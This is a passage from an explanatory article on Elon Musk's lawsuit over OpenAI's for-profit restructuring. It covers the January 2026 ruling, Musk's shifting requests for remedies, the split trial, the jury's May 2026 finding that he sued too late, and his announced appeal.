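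Musk answered that he had donated on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source. He said the founders had reassured him whenever he became suspicious and had then changed OpenAI gradually, so he could not have seen the full extent of the change until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He called OpenAI's announcements "bare bones" and said they did not reveal that it had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the subsidiary, or that the profit cap was "illusory".

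The word "illusory" helped Musk on timing but, like his lawyers' calculation in May, undercut their complaint about the loss of the caps.

### The ruling of January 2026

Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said at the hearing on 7 January that there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure. On 15 January she denied OpenAI's motion in full.

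She again held, as in March 2025, that Musk could sue as a settlor, this time explaining her reasons at length. In the main California precedent, from 1964, the court found no policy against "supplementing the Attorney General's power" with suits by people who have a special interest in a charitable trust. She also rejected OpenAI's reading of the UCLA professorship case, which Musk had cited in 2024. OpenAI said the donor in that case could sue because the money would return to him if UCLA broke the terms, but she noted that it would have gone to another University of California medical school.

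This part of the ruling is open to challenge. An older edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law that California's Supreme Court had followed, expressly denied settlors the right to sue, but the current edition grants it. Gonzalez Rogers cited California courts that use the current edition for guidance, but OpenAI maintained that none had adopted this change.

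The judge found that Musk's use of intermediaries did not defeat his claim either. Pinkert had sued his own fund over its fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that received the money. The funds had also followed Musk's advice, and neither side identified a donation that failed to reach OpenAI. The judge wrote that a contrary rule would make "a large swath" of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

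The parties disputed whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, so that question went to trial. The judge did not accept that conditions count only if they go beyond a charity's existing mission. For example, a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust even though the hospital already does research.

The fraud claim survived largely because of private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017. That September, Altman had told Musk he was "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman had sent a similar assurance through Zilis. In November, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to it: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a social purpose. Gonzalez Rogers found that a jury could read the notes as evidence that he intended to deceive Musk, though they could also be read as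 the thoughts of someone who was undecided. By the time he wrote them, Musk had already stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million, but he kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, which the judge treated as evidence that he might have relied on the assurances.

Microsoft defeated two of the three claims against it but faced trial on the claim that it had helped OpenAI breach its duties to Musk. In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, almost three years before OpenAI published its December 2024 proposal. One of the plans' aims was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".

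Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss the attorneys general's approval of the recapitalization, and her account of the facts ends with a preliminary agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2025. She therefore neither accepted nor rejected Toberoff's claim that the states could not "sanitize" what OpenAI had done, but she did accept its premise that a donor may enforce a charitable trust alongside the state.

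She also left the jury to decide whether Musk had sued too late. He had known about the for-profit subsidiary since at least March 2019, but she found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the profit cap or how much the nonprofit had handed over, so jurors could reasonably disagree about whether he should have investigated sooner. In May 2026 the jury found that he had waited too long, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

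## 2026: the request to undo the restructuring, the verdict and the appeal

On 16 January 2026, the day after Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, Musk's lawyers told the court that he wanted money if he won, and mentioned an injunction only in general terms. In April, three weeks before the trial, they said undoing the restructuring was the most fundamental thing he was seeking.

### The January request for money

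In the January notice, Musk's lawyers sought disgorgement of $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion from Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits. They also planned to ask for punitive damages.

C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist and Musk's expert witness, calculated the figures. For OpenAI, he multiplied the company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the part of the nonprofit's value he credited to Musk. PYMNTS reported that the filing used a company value of roughly $500 billion, and Wazzan credited Musk with 50% to 75%. The table below applies his formula to the 26% that the nonprofit received in the October deal.

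| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Company value | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Nonprofit's 26% share | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| Part credited to Musk | 50% | 75% |
| Result | $65 billion | $97.5 billion |
| Musk's figure | $65.5 billion | $109.4 billion |

The low result nearly matches Musk's low figure. His high figure would require the nonprofit's share to be about 29%, or the company to be worth about $560 billion.

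Wazzan had four grounds for crediting Musk with so much, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026): Musk's share of the funding before he left in 2018, the stake proposed for him in a 2017 draft list of shareholders, his current stake in xAI, and his non-financial help. The second and third are weak evidence of what Musk contributed, because the founders never agreed on the 2017 proposal and xAI is a different company. Gonzalez Rogers still let Wazzan testify, writing that the issue was whether his method was reliable, not whether she agreed with him.

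Musk's lawyers compared him to an early investor in a startup, who may earn many times what he put in. But Musk had given his money to a charity, and a donor does not normally expect a return. Even the low figure for OpenAI was about 1,700 times the $38 million that PYMNTS reported he contributed. In May 2025 his lawyers had attacked OpenAI for removing a cap on investors' returns, which they put at 100 times the money invested. A large multiple is not wrong in itself, because disgorgement depends on what the defendant gained.

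OpenAI understood the notice to mean that the nonprofit would have to pay Musk personally, and Wazzan's evidence supports that reading. When OpenAI's lawyers asked how much of the gains he had calculated belonged to the nonprofit, he answered, "All of it." He also agreed that some of the nonprofit's economic interest "would transfer to Musk". A full award against OpenAI would therefore have taken at least half of the charity's stake. The request would have sent charitable assets to Musk, although Toberoff had complained in May 2025 that such assets were going to "private persons".

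### What Musk's trial lawyer said about the deal

Steven Molo led Musk's team at trial. At a hearing on 13 March, he and the judge discussed Musk's request to keep the attorneys general's decisions from the jury. According to OpenAI, Molo said that how OpenAI had reached its current status, and the attorneys general's part in it, had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". When the judge asked whether he would raise the terms of the October recapitalization, he said he would mention only that it had happened. Counsel also confirmed that Musk wanted the same remedy on all four claims.

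Gonzalez Rogers granted most of Musk's request on 25 March. OpenAI's witnesses could tell the jury that they had negotiated with the two states, but not what the states had decided. One reason was that nobody from either attorney general's office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers would have had no one to cross-examine. She also cited the clause in California's memorandum that disclaimed any effect on other cases.

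The ruling helped Musk, because the states' decisions were some of OpenAI's best evidence that the deal was fair to the charity. The judge ruled only on what jurors could hear, not on Toberoff's argument that the states could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct.

On 31 March Judge Gonzalez Rogers barred punitive damages because Musk's restitution claim was equitable, according to Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules*. In federal court, the judge decides equitable claims and can use a jury only for advice, so Musk's lawyers had to persuade her that their remedy was fair. This may be why they changed it a week later, since a judge was unlikely to think it fair to move a charity's assets to the owner of a competitor.

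### The April request to undo the deal

On 7 April, Musk gave up any remedy "directed to benefiting himself personally" (Musk, 2026, *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*). Toberoff and Molo signed the notice, which contained five requests. OpenAI objected to all of them three days later.

| Musk's request | OpenAI's main objection |
|---|---|
| An injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety, open research and public benefit | A federal judge would have to supervise its business decisions indefinitely |
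| Removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit | California lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal |
| Return to the nonprofit of Altman's and Brockman's equity and other personal gains | Wazzan had not calculated any gains for either man |
| Return to the nonprofit of all other improper gains, including those of Microsoft | Musk had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf |
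| Unwinding of the "for-profit conversion and restructuring" | Both states had approved the deal, and others had relied on it |

In their last request, which they called the one they wanted "most fundamentally", Musk's lawyers asked the court to restore OpenAI as a "bona fide public charity". They did not specify which earlier structure they meant. Reversing only the October deal would bring back the capped-profit company, which they had also attacked. Restoring the structure from before 2019 would mean dismantling the business in which Microsoft and others had invested. Their first request applied to "any for-profit subsidiary", which suggests that they expected one might survive.

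Musk's lawyers relied on a California statute that lets a plaintiff with standing sue to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust. That language is broad enough to cover unwinding a deal. Their examples of courts doing so were merger cases, including one in which a private company sued four years after the merger closed. Those cases show that courts can reverse a completed deal, but they concerned competition between businesses, not a donor's gifts to a charity.

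Toberoff told the Wall Street Journal that day that Musk "is not seeking a single dollar for himself" and wanted to "return everything that was taken from a public charity". According to OpenAI's filing, Toberoff added that this had been "the essence of his complaint from the outset" until OpenAI's "spin doctors" distorted it.

He was only partly right. In his May 2025 complaint, Musk had asked the court to halt the restructuring and impose a constructive trust, which could have protected the charity's assets. But he had also sought damages, and his lawyers' January notice had described him as the person entitled to the money. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk's "amended" notice of remedies* (2026) pointed out that the notice did not direct the money to the nonprofit.

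### How strong OpenAI's objections were

OpenAI had good reason to complain that the new requests came too late. In January, it had asked Musk's lawyers to identify any other relief they wanted. They refused but promised to include it in their proposed jury instructions, which OpenAI said they never did. They had also persuaded the judge to exclude the states' decisions as irrelevant, then asked her to reverse the deal those decisions had allowed. OpenAI would need that evidence to defend the deal, although the judge had left open the possibility of revisiting her ruling if Musk's lawyers raised the subject themselves.

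OpenAI overstated its case when it described the injunctions as "not pleaded in the complaint", because Musk had already asked for orders halting the restructuring and enforcing OpenAI's alleged promises. His request to remove Altman and Brockman departed much more clearly from what he had sought before.

OpenAI also argued that Musk's new request for money was a derivative claim, and the judge had ruled in 2025 that he could not bring derivative claims. That argument is less convincing for the charitable trust claim, because people who enforce a trust normally ask the court to restore its property to the trust. The judge had accepted that Musk could sue as a settlor, and it would be odd to let a settlor enforce a charitable purpose but recover money only for himself.

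OpenAI responded on the October deal by quoting Musk's expert David Schizer, who had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings. That left Musk without expert support for the remedy his lawyers now put first.

OpenAI added that reversing the deal would "unsettle the expectations" of people who had made plans based on it. Musk had weakened his position by waiting more than five months after the deal closed to ask for a reversal. By the time of the verdict, OPB reported that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and moving toward a stock market listing, so the number of people relying on the deal was likely to grow. But OpenAI and its investors knew Musk's suit was pending when they closed the deal.

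OpenAI's lawyers also objected that court supervision would displace the attorneys general, who still had authority over the nonprofit. That same month, OpenAI asked both states to investigate Musk.

### The judge puts off the question of remedies

In March, Gonzalez Rogers had decided not to split the trial, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026). She reconsidered after Musk changed his requests. On 13 April, she closed a hearing to the public and then indicated that she might split the trial, Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reported.

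Four days later, the judge expressed doubt that Musk could seek the new remedies at all, Swift and Miller reported in *As OpenAI trial looms, Musk's new proposed remedies draw US judge's skepticism* (2026). She also had "significant reservations" about his pledge to take nothing for himself. Toberoff's statement to the press evidently did not satisfy her. MLex's *Musk ordered by US judge to file pledge to not benefit* (2026) reported that she ordered Musk to file a sworn waiver by 20 April, covering himself, xAI and any fund he controlled.

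She then divided the trial into two phases, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). The jury would advise her on whether the defendants were liable, and she would hear arguments about remedies separately. This allowed the trial to start on time and left the dispute over unwinding the restructuring for the second phase.

### The claims that reached the jury

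Musk dropped his fraud and constructive fraud claims shortly before the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that the case against OpenAI then focused on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury would also consider whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the alleged trust.

The charitable trust claim named Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, only the unjust enrichment claim also named OpenAI Group PBC, the company created by the restructuring.

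Jury selection began on 27 April. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that the jurors heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Whether Musk had sued in time depended mainly on events well before the restructuring.

Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, according to FindLaw. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. He could still sue over earlier harm if, before the relevant date, he had neither discovered it nor known of facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect it.

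Musk said he learned in 2022 that OpenAI had broken its promise to stay a nonprofit. He had earlier told the court that he reached that conclusion in 2023. Either year was recent enough for the charitable trust claim, but for the unjust enrichment claim, he had to have learned of it after 5 August 2022.

OpenAI's lawyers showed that Musk had voiced suspicions long before then. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) reports that they got him to concede that he knew of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, and confronted him with his September 2020 tweet that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk testified that Altman had responded by assuring him that OpenAI was keeping to its nonprofit mission. Musk also said he had not considered the 2019 plan a breach, because a company with capped profits "hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal".

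### Whether the 2025 deal could have reset the deadline

Musk's lawyers could have used that last answer to get around the deadline. If capped profits were acceptable, they could have argued that OpenAI committed a new breach when it removed the caps in October 2025. The restructuring closed almost 15 months after Musk sued, so a claim based on it would almost certainly have met the deadline.

According to FindLaw, Musk relied on late discovery rather than arguing that the restructuring was a fresh breach. A fresh-breach argument would also have been hard to fit into the case his lawyers had built. They had not amended the complaint to challenge the completed deal, and Molo had told the judge he would say little about it. They had also called the profit cap "illusory", which made its removal look less important.

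### The verdict of 18 May

The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had filed both claims against OpenAI too late. According to Chakraborty's description of the verdict form, they answered that the statute of limitations barred each claim, then followed an instruction to skip the remaining questions. The skipped questions covered whether the defendants were liable, whether Musk had delayed unreasonably, and whether his own conduct should prevent him from winning.

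Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding as her own and dismissed the claims. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, according to The Decoder (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed, because it depended on the charitable trust claim.

The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached any such trust, or whether the October 2025 deal was lawful. Local News Matters reported that the remedies phase was already under way when the verdict arrived and would not continue. Musk therefore lost his chance to have the deal reversed at this trial, and the judge did not decide whether a reversal would be justified.

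### Toberoff's and Musk's reactions

Toberoff gave reporters outside the courthouse a one-word reaction, "Appeal," according to *Elon Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit Gets Tossed In Under 2 Hours* (Ashraf, 2026). He also said the ruling offered a "brand new formula for Silicon Valley", according to Inshorts' *Musk lawyer says ruling sets a 'new formula for Silicon Valley'*. He meant that startups could begin as nonprofits, then form for-profit companies to raise money and enrich their executives.

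That was an exaggeration. The jury found only that one donor had sued too late, and it did not endorse what OpenAI had done. An attorney general, or a donor who sued in time, could still challenge a similar conversion elsewhere. In January, Gonzalez Rogers had made such suits easier to bring by holding that donors like Musk could enforce a charitable trust.

Musk dismissed the outcome as a "calendar technicality". The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quoted him as saying the only question was "WHEN they did it", not whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". The jury did not decide whether they had. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". Molo described the decision as "technical" and said he respected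 it, but saw strong grounds for appeal.

### The announced appeal

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Several of his other claims, and OpenAI's counterclaims, were still pending. A party normally can't appeal until the trial court has resolved the whole case, so Molo said he expected to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal sooner.

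She suggested that Musk could have difficulty winning an appeal, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and what Musk should have suspected before the deadlines is largely a factual question. Subburam argued that the issue was closer than the quick verdict implied, because the judge had found enough conflicting evidence to hold a trial. But conflicting evidence makes a verdict harder to overturn, since reasonable jurors could have decided either way. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal error by the judge, for example in how she explained the deadlines to the jury.
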